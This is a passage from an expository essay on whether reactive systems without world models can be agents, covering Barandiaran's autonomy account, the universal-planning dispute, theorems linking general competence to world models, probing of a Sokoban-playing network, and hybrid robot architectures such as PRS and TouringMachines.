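| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is the source | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a food gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No | No |
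| Allen | No | Arguably | No | No |

The asymmetry condition took the most work to define. Barandiaran and colleagues considered requiring the agent to supply the energy for its actions, but the wind supplies most of the energy for a gliding bird's flight. They also considered statistical measures of whether the agent influences its environment or the reverse, but these would hardly distinguish a person diving off a cliff from one falling off it, since gravity and air resistance dominate both descents.

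Their solution was to look at who changes the conditions of the interaction. Let *S* be the state of the agent, *E* the state of the environment and *Q* the set of conditions on how they interact. Each state changes in a way that depends on both:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

So far the two sides are on a par. The asymmetry is that, during certain intervals, the agent's state changes some of the conditions, *p*, in *Q*:

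Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Before the jump, the diver is interacting with solid ground. A few muscle movements change that condition and put the diver in free fall. Someone who slips also ends up in free fall, but without having brought it about this way. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, so this part of the definition still depends on an observer.

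### The bacterium, the thermostat and the robot

Bacteria are the clearest case of agency without a represented goal. *E. coli*, for example, swims by rotating its flagella, the thin filaments on its surface. When they turn in one direction, it swims roughly straight, and when some reverse, it tumbles and sets off in a new, random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. Suppose it can move only up or down the gradient, swims 20 micrometres a second, and has runs that last an average of two seconds going up and one second going down. Half of its runs go each way, so an average pair takes it 40 micrometres up and 20 down.

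Nothing in the cell stands for the direction of the food. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, the bacterium has no access to its own movements through space and is affected only by a concentration that goes up and down. But it has to retain a trace of the recent concentration to respond to a rise, so it is not purely reactive in the strict sense, and the trace represents a feature of the world in the thin sense. The bacterium is therefore a counterexample only to the half of the premise that requires a representation of the goal.

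On this account, a bacterium's goal is to continue to exist. The chemical reactions inside the cell produce its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the reactions need. Each process in this network depends on others and would run down without them. The network makes the cell an individual and also provides a norm, because some conditions keep the network going and others destroy it. Unlike a planet following the law of gravity, a bacterium can fail to do what it must to survive.

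Even the bacterium is a somewhat doubtful case. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to treat behaviour that benefits an organism but comes from a mechanism, such as a reflex, that works independently of the rest of the organism. Some bacteria swim towards chemicals they can't use, which suggests that their swimming does not always depend on their metabolism. The case in the paper's table is specifically one where swimming does depend on metabolism.

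Unlike the bacterium, a thermostat does not depend for its existence on the temperature it maintains. If the room stays at 12 degrees all winter, the occupants suffer but the thermostat is unharmed. People also decide what counts as part of the thermostat, such as whether to include the heater.

The same is true of Allen, even though it is active. Barandiaran and colleagues write that people usually call robots agents for two reasons: their parts are joined into one moving thing, and they perform in a way that an observer or designer finds useful or coherent. Neither reason gives a robot an identity or a norm of its own. Allen avoids people because Brooks wanted it to, and if it ran into someone at low speed, nothing in it would be worse off.

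Suppose Brooks had given his robot Allen a rechargeable battery and a layer that took it to a socket when the charge was low. Allen's continued activity would then depend on its behaviour, one feature that Barandiaran and colleagues want models of agency to include. But only its movement would depend on recharging. The wheels, case and wiring would last just as well without power, so the robot would still fall well short of a network in which every process depends on others.

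This account excludes Allen because it didn't maintain itself, not because it lacked representations. Toto had a map with its destination on it, and Shakey had a symbolic model and a planner, but neither maintained itself any more than Allen did. A critic of reactive robots can't use this account to show that deliberative ones are better candidates for agency.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the account as requiring metabolism, but the paper claims only that being alive is sufficient for agency in conditions that require an organism to regulate its interactions, not that life is necessary. Habits, or patterns of activity in a nervous system, might also form a self-sustaining network, which the paper presents as an opportunity for robotics. Barandiaran's later article, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), follows the same idea from the self-maintenance of protocells to human autonomy.

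One objection is that people often act for goals that don't help them survive, and sometimes for goals that will kill them. The paper answers that people also maintain other kinds of identity, including psychological and social ones. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because almost any persistent pattern of behaviour might then count as something the agent maintains. A critic could also object that natural selection already explains why bacteria swim towards food, so calling them agents adds no explanation. That may be a good reason for biologists to avoid the word, but it doesn't show that bacteria represent their goals.

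### Who fixes an implicit goal

If a goal can be implicit in a system's structure, something has to determine which of the results the system regularly produces is its goal. Kirsh describes a simple creature that eats sugar in a world of slow predators. It has separate modules for feeding, running away, stopping short and wandering, and its wiring determines which one takes priority. As the world changes, the creature behaves *as if* it were choosing between goals, although its preferences exist only in the connections between modules.

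A robot's structure alone does not determine its goal. Suppose an artist built an exact copy of Brooks's can-fetching robot Herbert to entertain visitors to a gallery. If the copy dropped a can and everyone laughed, Herbert's designers would call this a failure, but the artist might call it a success. Both robots would have the same wiring, so the difference must lie in what their makers wanted.

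This seems to favour stored goals. STRIPS stores its goal as a formula and can test whether its model satisfies that formula, so it applies a standard of success to its own work. But a user typed the formula in, and nothing happens to the program if the robot never gets the box to the right place. What the formula means in the room also depends partly on the people who wrote the program and connected it to a robot.

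"Its own standard" can therefore mean a standard that the system applies or one that matters to its continued existence. STRIPS applies a standard. A thermostat set to 20 degrees also does so in a modest way, and Allen does so when it compares how far it has travelled with how far it was meant to go. A bacterium has a standard that matters to its continued existence but, as far as anyone knows, never compares its situation with a representation of survival. A person looking for food because she is hungry has both kinds of standard.

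The premise is about standards that a system applies, since applying a standard requires something inside the system to stand for the goal. Barandiaran and colleagues are concerned with standards that matter to the system. They do not deny that a norm may come partly from outside an agent. People take on social norms from others, but they make those norms their own and are then affected by whether they meet them. A clerk who files papers because her employer told her to is acting for a goal, and she may lose her job if she doesn't file them.

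Requiring both kinds of standard would exclude bacteria and almost all existing robots, while requiring at least one would admit thermostats. Someone who wants to count Toto but not a thermostat as an agent needs a different criterion, such as how many goals a system can pursue or how flexibly it pursues them, and both are matters of degree.

### Recent arguments for a model and a comparison

Some recent authors have again made a world model part of the definition of agency. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 and exercise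 is worth +5. Walking is therefore worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't, and its expected utility is

0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

The person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher than −3. Bacteria, thermostats and Allen don't compare options in this way.

Adlam and colleagues support their conditions partly with psychology. In one experiment they cite, people had the strongest sense of agency when they could choose between actions with different outcomes, as measured by how close together in time they judged an action and its effect to be. Such results concern how acting feels to creatures that can deliberate, so they are weak evidence about what agency requires in creatures that can't. Adlam and colleagues also cite mathematical results that link general competence to world models, but those concern what a system can do rather than what agency requires.

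They offer their conditions as an account of the agency people show in everyday deliberation, not as a requirement on every agent, and they allow that different fields need different concepts. They aim to show that a purely quantum system can't have this kind of agency, because deliberation as they describe it involves copying the world model once for each option, and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. They set thermostats and cells aside as agent-like only in a broad, metaphorical sense, but don't argue that simpler notions of agency are mistaken.

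Toto built its own map and reliably took the shortest known route, so it arguably satisfied all three conditions if a shorter route counts as a better outcome. But it never copied the map. Instead, excitation spread along all the routes at once in a single network, and this selected the shortest one. Either Toto did not compare options, or comparing options does not always require a separate copy of the model for each.

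Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency, which emphasizes autonomy and goal-directedness, is too simple to match people's intuitions about agents. Drawing on Davidson, they count a system as an agent only if its actions arise from its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and can be explained by those internal states.

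Wilson and colleagues build these requirements into a program that moves through a T-shaped maze. The program can go left, go right or consult a cue, and it may find things such as cheese or a shock. Its beliefs are probabilities for the possible states of the maze, its desires are probabilities that favour some observations over others, and it chooses actions by combining the two. By altering the program's internal model, they produce versions with zero, intermediate and high agency. They measure agency by empowerment, which is how much information an agent's choice of action can carry about what it expects to observe. Empowerment is one bit if two actions reliably lead to two different observations, and zero if every action leads to the same observation.

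An observer could calculate a similar quantity for a thermostat, because switching the heater on or off leads to different temperature readings later. A high score therefore shows that a system's actions make a difference, but not that the system anticipates it. The requirement of beliefs and desires has to come from the appeal to Davidson and to intuition, and Frankfurt used his spider example to challenge that starting point. *Agency*, a book by the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie (2026), makes the related criticism that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency.

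The account in *Defining Agency* suggests a different objection. The maze program explicitly represents its goal as a preference for cheese over shocks, but its designers chose that preference, and the program neither eats the cheese nor is harmed by the shock.

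## What a system without a world model cannot do

The second premise of the argument against reactive agents is that acting for a goal requires representations of the goal and of the world. This may be easier to defend as a claim about competence. A bacterium can reach food without a model of its surroundings, but a system might need one to both pursue many different goals and cope when things go wrong. Researchers can test this version of the premise by building systems and finding out where they fail, and they can prove parts of it.

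### Activities that the situation does not determine

Kirsh thought perception alone can guide a creature, without it representing alternative courses of action, if it can perceive enough cues from where it is and if following those cues never causes irreversible trouble later. Jigsaw puzzles are a favourable case. A piece that fits now will still be right later, and placing it never spoils another correct move, so the player doesn't have to look ahead.

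He listed five kinds of activity that are likely to break this condition:

- dealing with other agents, which often means predicting what they will do
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, for example by taking precautions against a future danger
- understanding a situation from an objective point of view, as when someone follows a new recipe or takes advice
- solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper a parcel will need
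- creative activities such as conversation, music and mime, which nothing in the surroundings prompts

His example of making tea combines several of these. Whoever makes it must put out enough water, tea, cups, saucers and biscuits for everyone, and cannot tell just by looking at a cup on a shelf whether it will be needed. Once everything is laid out, a robot like Brooks's might be able to pour and stir. Loading the tray is harder, because the right place for a plate depends on what still has to be loaded, how well the things stack, and how steady the load must be on the way to the parlour.

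Wooldridge and Jennings quote a similar list from the computer scientist Innes Ferguson's doctoral thesis of 1992. Ferguson held that a system that doesn't deliberate can succeed only if three conditions hold:

1. The stimuli that determine the right actions are always present and easy to identify.
2. The task has no overall constraints that the system must reason about while acting.
3. A fixed ranking, built into the system's structure in advance, can represent its goals.

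A tea-making robot in the kitchen fails to meet condition 1 if the guests are in the parlour, and condition 2 because the numbers of cups, saucers and guests have to match. Kirsh's example of a failure to meet condition 3 is a choice between an unappetising breakfast and a voucher for a five-course lunch. He would take the voucher, but a robot that ranked hunger above everything else would eat the breakfast. Adding taste, comfort and diet to the ranking doesn't help much, because people weigh such things against each other rather than always putting the same one first.

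Some of these limits are less strict than they seem. Pengi fights bees without predicting where they will fly, and Toto travels to landmarks it can't sense. Kirsh allowed that linked finite state machines might cope with a future that depends in a simple way on the present. But he argued that when the future branches, the same perception may precede outcomes that call for different actions, and he found it hard to see how a creature could choose the right action without concepts. This is a judgement about what designers could achieve, not a proof. He also suggested that a creature could get around the problem by being tuned to the future beforehand.

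### The dispute over universal plans

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed automating this tuning. Before the robot starts, a planner takes descriptions of the possible actions, much like those in STRIPS, and works out a response for every situation that could arise. The resulting "universal plan" replaces all the ordinary plans the robot might have needed, and events determine which part of it the robot carries out. In his example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders about knocking them over. The Tower of Hanoi table is also a universal plan, but for a much more predictable world.

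Two years later, the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that such plans would be impossibly large. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the robot can carry out at once, and then counted:

1. Suppose the robot has *n* sensors, each either on or off, and every combination is possible. Then there are 2ⁿ situations.
2. Even a plan that only settles whether to act has two options in each situation, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such plans.
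3. Suppose the robot stores its plan as a circuit of *g* logic gates with two inputs each. A gate can be one of 16 types, and each of its inputs comes from one of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. With a single output, that allows at most 16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1) circuits.
4. There are enough circuits for all the plans only if *g* is very large, on the order of 2ⁿ.

With 20 sensors, the two numbers meet at about 31,000 gates. With 40 sensors, they meet at about 15 billion.

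Ginsberg knew that some plans need far fewer gates, but he doubted that the useful ones were among them. If the baby keeps moving the first block, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice might depend on whose baby it is. His other example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", where the blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 possible arrangements. He did not object to preparing for likely events, and thought an approximate plan was reasonable for playing a video game.

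Chapman replied that the count applies to arbitrary functions, and that useful tasks are not arbitrary. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, since the number of images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. To make the point, he spent a day writing Blockhead, a program with 152 gates and a visual system like Pengi's. It copies any stack of blocks it sees, including one that spells "fruitcake":

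1. Blockhead puts a marker on any block and moves it down until it reaches the table, then back up one block. The marker is now at the bottom of a stack.
2. It moves the marker to the right, from stack to stack, until there is nothing further. This is the stack to copy.
3. It puts another marker on a block with the same letter as the marked one, and a third on top of whatever is piled on that block.
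4. It moves the pile to the table, one block at a time, until the block it wants is clear.
5. It adds that block to the new stack, moves the first marker up one block, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until the marker is over empty space.

Chapman ran the system with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them. It succeeds because it ignores nearly everything about the arrangement. It digs out a block the same way whichever blocks are on top, whereas a planner that lists every block's position treats each pile as a different situation.

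Ginsberg was right that almost all universal plans are too big to store, though as Chapman argued, this doesn't make every interesting task too hard. But Blockhead isn't a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense, because its markers stay in place from one step to the next, which lets it act differently when the blocks look the same. Chapman stressed this himself, and for the same reason denied that Pengi is reactive. He therefore showed that a little memory and well-chosen perception can replace an enormous table, but not that a small table would have been enough.

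Blockhead also relies partly on its vision to solve the fruitcake problem. Ginsberg had complained that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson solved it only by adding sensors that indicated which block to move first. Blockhead's visual operations are much more general, except for its ability to find a given letter in one step. Chapman admitted that this ability was unrealistic, but pointed out that colours would work as well as letters. He also accepted that Pengi works in only one domain, doesn't improve with practice and can't handle some new kinds of situation.

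*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) takes a more modest position, describing universal plans as stored responses for classes of situations, which save time but use more space. Schoppers disliked both extremes, but thought the time saved was worth the extra space. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) separates plans that specify an action for every situation from caches that cover only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg thought that Chapman and Schoppers both accepted this distinction. It leaves open what a robot should do in a situation its cache doesn't cover.

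### Small, fast and complete

Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, judged that neither side had settled the matter rigorously. They asked for a universal plan whose size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and which reaches the goal in a finite number of steps from every situation where the goal is reachable.

They proved that no method can supply small, fast universal plans for all planning problems unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a series of ever larger classes of computational problems, and it collapses if the classes are all the same from some level up. They describe this as widely conjectured to be false. Their proof translates logic puzzles into planning problems so that a small, fast universal plan would quickly solve every puzzle of a given size. The computer scientist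 Bart Selman had earlier proved a similar result for plans that always take the shortest route.

Dropping the limit on either size or time makes the problem easy. A table with an entry for every situation can be fast, because a robot can find the right entry by checking one fact after another, but the table is exponentially large. A planner that starts afresh before every action, which is in effect the forgetful planner, can be small but may take exponentially long. So the result limits any system that must be small, fast and complete, including a planner, and a symbolic world model doesn't remove that limit.

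The forgetful planner can get stuck in a loop. Jonsson and colleagues give the example of a robot whose goal is to open a door in a room with a lamp. When the lamp is on, its planner produces "switch the lamp off, then open the door". When the lamp is off, it produces "switch the lamp on, then open the door". Either plan would work, but the robot carries out only the first step before planning again, so it switches the lamp on and off forever. This doesn't happen if the planner always finds a shortest plan, because each step then brings the robot one step closer to the goal.

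### Two places that look alike

If its size is not limited, a purely reactive system can be very capable when every state of the world looks different to it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a lemma that if every state is reachable from every other, then for any destination there is a fixed rule, with one action for each state, that eventually gets there with probability 1. A reactive system has trouble when two states look the same to it but require different actions.

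Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five squares with a charger on square 3. It can detect the charger and the walls at the two ends, but squares 2 and 4 look alike. At an end wall it turns back. On squares 2 and 4, a deterministic rule has to give the same action every time. If the rule is "go right", the robot reaches the charger from square 2 in one move. From square 4 it goes to square 5, turns back to 4, goes right again, and never reaches the charger. If the rule is "go left", the robot reaches the charger from square 4 but never from square 2.

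The robot can do better by tossing a coin on blank squares. Let *T* be the average number of moves to the charger from square 4. Half the time the robot gets there in one move. Otherwise it spends two moves going to the end and back, and is where it started:

*T* = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + *T*)

This gives *T* = 3, and the same is true of square 2. With one bit of memory, the robot can do better still by going right until it has touched the right-hand wall and going left from then on.

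| Rule on a blank square | Moves from square 2 | Moves from square 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 1 | Never arrives |
| Toss a coin | 3 on average | 3 on average |
| Go right, but left after touching the right-hand wall | 1 | 3 |

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that the best randomized memoryless policy can outperform the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin. Littman (1994) proved in *Memoryless Policies* that finding a good deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

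Randomising helps here because a wrong turn wastes only two moves. If each end of the corridor had an open stairwell instead of a wall, the coin-tossing robot would fall half the time. This is another example of Kirsh's condition about irreversible trouble.

Random choices can also make up for a lack of space. Jonsson and colleagues found a class of planning problems that have small, fast universal plans if the plans may choose randomly and the guarantee of success is probabilistic. In the worst case, these problems are as hard as planning in general. When they compared their random planner with a standard deterministic one, neither was consistently faster.

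A purely reactive system can fail at a goal with several stages even when it observes everything. Suppose a robot starts in a hall between a kitchen and a study, and has to visit the kitchen and then the study. It identifies each room perfectly, and its instructions are always in view. But in the hall it perceives the same thing before and after visiting the kitchen, so if its rule there is to enter the kitchen, it will keep going back. It needs to remember where it has been, which requires far less than a model of the building.

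### Why a good regulator need not contain a model

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems to give a general proof that control requires a model. A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as it becomes less predictable. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state of the system it regulates. If *s* is the state and *r* the response, then *r* = *h*(*s*) for some function *h*, and they called *h* a model.

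The trouble is that *h* can be almost anything. Suppose a regulator keeps a room's temperature steady by opening or shutting a window:

| Weather | Temperature with the window shut | Temperature with the window open |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 degrees | 12 degrees |
| Mild | 20 degrees | 18 degrees |
| Hot | 20 degrees | 27 degrees |

The best regulator always keeps the window shut. The entropy is then zero, and *h* gives "shut" for all three kinds of weather. In the theorem's sense, a stuck window is a model of the weather, although it does not vary with the weather and nobody could use it to predict anything. Richens and colleagues also object that the "model" may be a constant function. They argue that the theorem establishes only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, which is not meaningful evidence of a model.

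### A world model in the policy

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, set out to prove the stronger claim. By a world model they mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state. Anyone who has these numbers can simulate the environment. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- **The environment** has finitely many states and at least two actions. What happens next depends only on the present state and action, with probabilities that never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
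- **The agent** observes the state fully and has a deterministic policy, which fixes its action given its goal and everything that has happened so far.
- **Goals** are sequences of sub-goals, each for now, the next step or some later time. A goal may also offer a choice between sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
- **Competence** means that for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has δ = 0, and an agent that may fail completely has δ = 1.

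Nothing in this list mentions how the agent works inside. It could be a planner, a neural network or a gigantic table.

The proof describes a way to recover the model by giving the agent either-or goals and observing what it does. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.7, and someone who doesn't know this number wants to find it out from the robot's policy:

1. The observer offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can ring a bell and then push the closed door ten times, in which case the door must open at most *r* times. Or it can flash a light and push ten times, in which case the door must open more than *r* times.
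2. The robot's first action reveals which alternative it has chosen.
3. If *r* is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35 and the chance of more than six is 0.65, so a perfect robot flashes the light. If *r* is 7, the chances are 0.62 and 0.38, so it rings the bell.
4. A perfect robot switches at exactly this point only if the door's probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

With 100 pushes, the switch comes at *r* = 70, which narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. The observer needs only the robot's choices and never has to see the door move. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

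An imperfect agent may choose the worse alternative when the two are about equally likely, so the switching point is less exact. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, this bound is 0.22 for a perfect agent with goals of depth 10, and 0.065 at depth 100. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, reaches the same 0.065 at depth 1,000. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model encoded in its policy if it succeeds even that often on long enough goals. But even a perfect agent may know almost nothing about a rare event. If the event has a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at depth 100 is about 0.0045, over four times the probability itself.

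### The exception for immediate goals

The theorem gives no useful bound when *n* is 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could give one. They consider "myopic" agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Even a perfect myopic agent's policy places no limits on the probabilities.

Suppose one button opens a door with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.2. A perfect myopic agent presses the better button. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.98, or 0.02 and 0.01. It only needs the right button wired to the right goal. Many of the reactions in Brooks's robots are like this. The Collide module in his robot Allen stops the robot when something is directly ahead, without estimating how likely a collision is.

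Purely reactive systems in the strict sense mostly fall outside the theorem for another reason. The robot in the hall cannot visit the kitchen and then the study, although a robot with memory would certainly succeed. So in a building with such a hall, no deterministic purely reactive system meets the competence assumption, even for goals of depth 2. The theorem does cover systems with memory but no explicit model. That would include the kind of robot Brooks hoped to build, if it became general enough.

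### How much the theorem proves

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on varying amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell at about the rate in the theorem as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. These results are encouraging, but the environment was very small.

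According to the paper, the proof has two limits. It covers only environments that the agent observes fully, and it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about things it can't observe. The proof also shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

The second limit matters most for the argument about agency. A robot in the building with the stiff door could act from a table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. By the theorem, an observer could work out from the table that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. But no entry stands for that number, and the robot doesn't use it to choose an action. The information is spread over many entries for different goals, and the robot uses only a few of them on any occasion. This information is a world model because an observer can make predictions from it, but it isn't a symbolic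 representation, and it is doubtful whether it is a representation even in the thin sense.

Richens and colleagues also go beyond their proof when they write that a general agent must have "learned" a model. The proof applies to the finished policy, regardless of how it was produced. An engineer who knew all the probabilities could have filled in the table, just as the designers of Pengi supplied much of its foresight.

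Richens and colleagues present Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model as the view they are testing, and they conclude from their theorem that any general agent must learn a model. Building a general agent therefore can't avoid the difficulty of finding out how the world works. But Brooks objected to explicit models that a central system consults, and a general agent might still have none, so he could accept the theorem without giving up much.

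### Planning inside networks trained without a model

Examining a system's internals can show whether it uses a world model. Researchers call a learning system "model-free" if it learns which actions bring reward without being given a world model or a planning procedure. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of this kind that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push made without looking ahead can leave a box permanently stuck in a corner.

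The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal activity. For each square of the warehouse, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would later step onto it and the direction in which the player would later push a box off it. Together these predictions formed a route that the network had not yet carried out. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different route, the player tended to follow that one, so the activity was guiding the player's behaviour. The network appeared to build its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

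The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move, whereas a fixed table gains nothing from extra time. The network's ability to use this time emerged in training together with its internal plans. Ginsberg suggested in 1989 that improving one's performance through more mental effort is a reasonable mark of cognitive behaviour.

Richens and colleagues point out that a probe is itself a trained system, so it can be unclear whether a world model found by probing is in the network, in the probe or in the two together. Bush and colleagues altered the network's activity and observed the effect on its behaviour, which makes it less likely that the plan was only in the probe. But they studied only one network and one puzzle, and other model-free systems may rely on simpler habits.

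The Sokoban network isn't purely reactive in the strict sense, because it has an internal memory that carries over from step to step. It also has internal states that represent future events and guide what it does, even though its designers gave it no symbolic model or planner and trained it only to choose good actions. Judged by its design and training alone, it would have looked like a good example of a reactive system in the looser sense. How people built or trained a system is therefore poor evidence about whether it represents the world.

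### Limited agents and non-agents

Each of these results shows that a system without a certain feature can't do a certain thing. To conclude that such a system is not an agent, we must also assume that every agent can do that thing. Richens and colleagues don't assume this. They call a myopic policy an agent, and the word "general" in their title restricts their claim to agents with a wide range of goals.

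Adding the assumption would exclude many things that seem to act for goals. Kirsh remarks that animals are notoriously bad at the kind of allocation that making tea requires, but a dog that can't lay a table for six can still look for its bone. Nobody can carry out every sequence of a hundred sub-goals at close to the best possible rate. A beginner at Sokoban gets boxes stuck in corners, but it is more natural to say that the beginner acts for a goal and fails than to say that the beginner is not an agent.

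Someone could still reserve "agent" for systems that pursue many goals over long periods, as some recent definitions in computer science do. Allen and the thermostat would then not be agents because they can do so little, and the theorem explains part of what they lack. But this doesn't rescue the original argument, which was meant to exclude systems because of how they work. If a system without an explicit model became general enough to qualify, its policy would encode a world model anyway. In the sense of "model" that the theorem supports, the second premise would then be true of that system, but the third premise, that it has no representation of the world, would be false. For systems with narrower abilities, the theorem gives no reason to believe the second premise.

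## Hybrid architectures

A hybrid architecture joins a fast reactive part to a slower part that models the world and plans. Many researchers built such systems from the late 1980s because a robot that can't look ahead fails at some tasks, while one that stops to plan may respond too late. Wooldridge and Jennings note that the reactive part often takes precedence so that the machine can respond quickly to important events. The designs differ mainly in how the parts share control, which matters for agency because the planner runs the machine in some designs and only provides advice when another component requests it in others.

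### The Procedural Reasoning System

Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, described the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which controlled a robot called Flakey. They imagined a robot that assists astronauts on a space station. If it is on its way to fetch a wrench and detects a warning light for one of the station's jets, it should deal with the jet first and then fetch the wrench. A system like STRIPS can't do this, because it completes its plan before the robot moves and keeps to the goal its user gave it.

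PRS has four stores of information:

- **Beliefs** are facts in first-order logic. The user supplies some, and the system adds others as it observes and draws conclusions.
- **Goals** describe behaviour over a stretch of time. A goal can be to make something true, to test whether it is true, or to keep it true throughout.
- **The plan library** contains ready-made procedures. Each has a condition that determines when it is useful and a body that consists mostly of subgoals.
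- **Intentions** are the procedures the system is currently carrying out, arranged in a stack.

A program called the interpreter compares the conditions in the library with the current beliefs and goals, chooses a procedure that fits, and puts it on the stack. It works out the details of each subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal. A route plan may therefore be as rough as "go to the end of the corridor, turn right, then go to the third room on the left", and other procedures read the sonars and count the doorways. The interpreter looks for relevant procedures again whenever a belief or goal changes, so a new fact can interrupt a plan or even route planning.

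The robot Flakey planned routes, found its way out of its room and along several hallways, and stopped when something completely blocked its path. It also interrupted its task to diagnose a jet failure that a person simulated from a keyboard.

PRS has explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, so it fits the view that an agent acts on beliefs and plans about as well as any program does. But it also has goals that it doesn't represent. Some of its procedures respond only to facts, such as the presence of an obstacle, and Georgeff and Lansky write that a goal of avoiding obstacles or staying safe is implicit in them. If acting for a goal requires representing it, then the robot Flakey acts when it heads for a room but not when it swerves round a box on the way. A defender of the requirement could answer that the swerve is part of the larger action, like a driver's gear change. But then the same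 procedure would be part of an action during an errand and a reflex at any other time.

### Parallel layers in TouringMachines

PRS uses a single mechanism for both reacting and planning. In *TouringMachines*, Ferguson (1992) separated them into layers that run at the same time. The machines are simulated vehicles that must reach a destination by a deadline, along paths that also contain obstacles, traffic lights and other vehicles. The reactive layer has fixed responses to sudden events. The planning layer builds routes from a library of partial plans. The modelling layer keeps models of its own vehicle and the others, and uses them to predict conflicts, such as two vehicles reaching the same point at once.

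Each layer receives percepts directly and can send commands to the motors. In each short time slice, a layer may send at most one command, and the motors can carry out only one. The layers issue commands independently, so conflicts are inevitable, and two sets of control rules resolve them. Censor rules hide parts of the percept from a layer at the start of a slice, and suppressor rules delete commands at the end.

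Suppose a vehicle is about to turn left at a junction, as its route requires, when an obstacle appears close in front of it:

1. The sensors produce a record of the obstacle, with its position, speed, size and type.
2. No censor rule applies, so all three layers receive the record.
3. The reactive layer sends a command to steer right, away from the obstacle. The planning layer sends a command to steer left, and the modelling layer sends nothing.
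4. A suppressor rule deletes planned turns when an obstacle is this close. One command remains, and the vehicle steers right.
5. The reactive layer receives confirmation that the motors carried out its command. The planning layer receives none, so it can try its turn again later.
6. If the detour means that the vehicle will miss its deadline, the modelling layer can send the planning layer a new task.

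If the modelling layer takes over handling the obstacle, a censor rule can hide the obstacle from the reactive layer in later time slices, so that the reflex doesn't interfere with the detour.

The suppressor rule in step 4 is made up for this example. One of Ferguson's own rules instead overrides the reactive layer, deleting its command to steer away from the lane marking when the vehicle intends to overtake. No layer has permanent priority. Ferguson calls the agents' plans resources for action rather than strict recipes, much as Suchman described people's plans.

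### Passing control up and down in InteRRaP

Control rules become hard to write as the machine grows. Ferguson relies on the designer to ensure that at most one suppressor rule applies in any situation and that this rule leaves at most one command. If each of three layers could send any of nine commands or none, there would be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, even before the designer considered differences between situations. Müller makes this criticism in *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents* (1998) and presents his own architecture, InteRRaP, as a simpler alternative.

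InteRRaP also has three layers. The lowest contains patterns of behaviour, the middle one makes plans for a single robot, and the highest makes joint plans with other robots. A higher layer becomes active only when the layer below can't handle a situation and sends a request upwards. Its decisions then pass down until a pattern of behaviour produces a movement.

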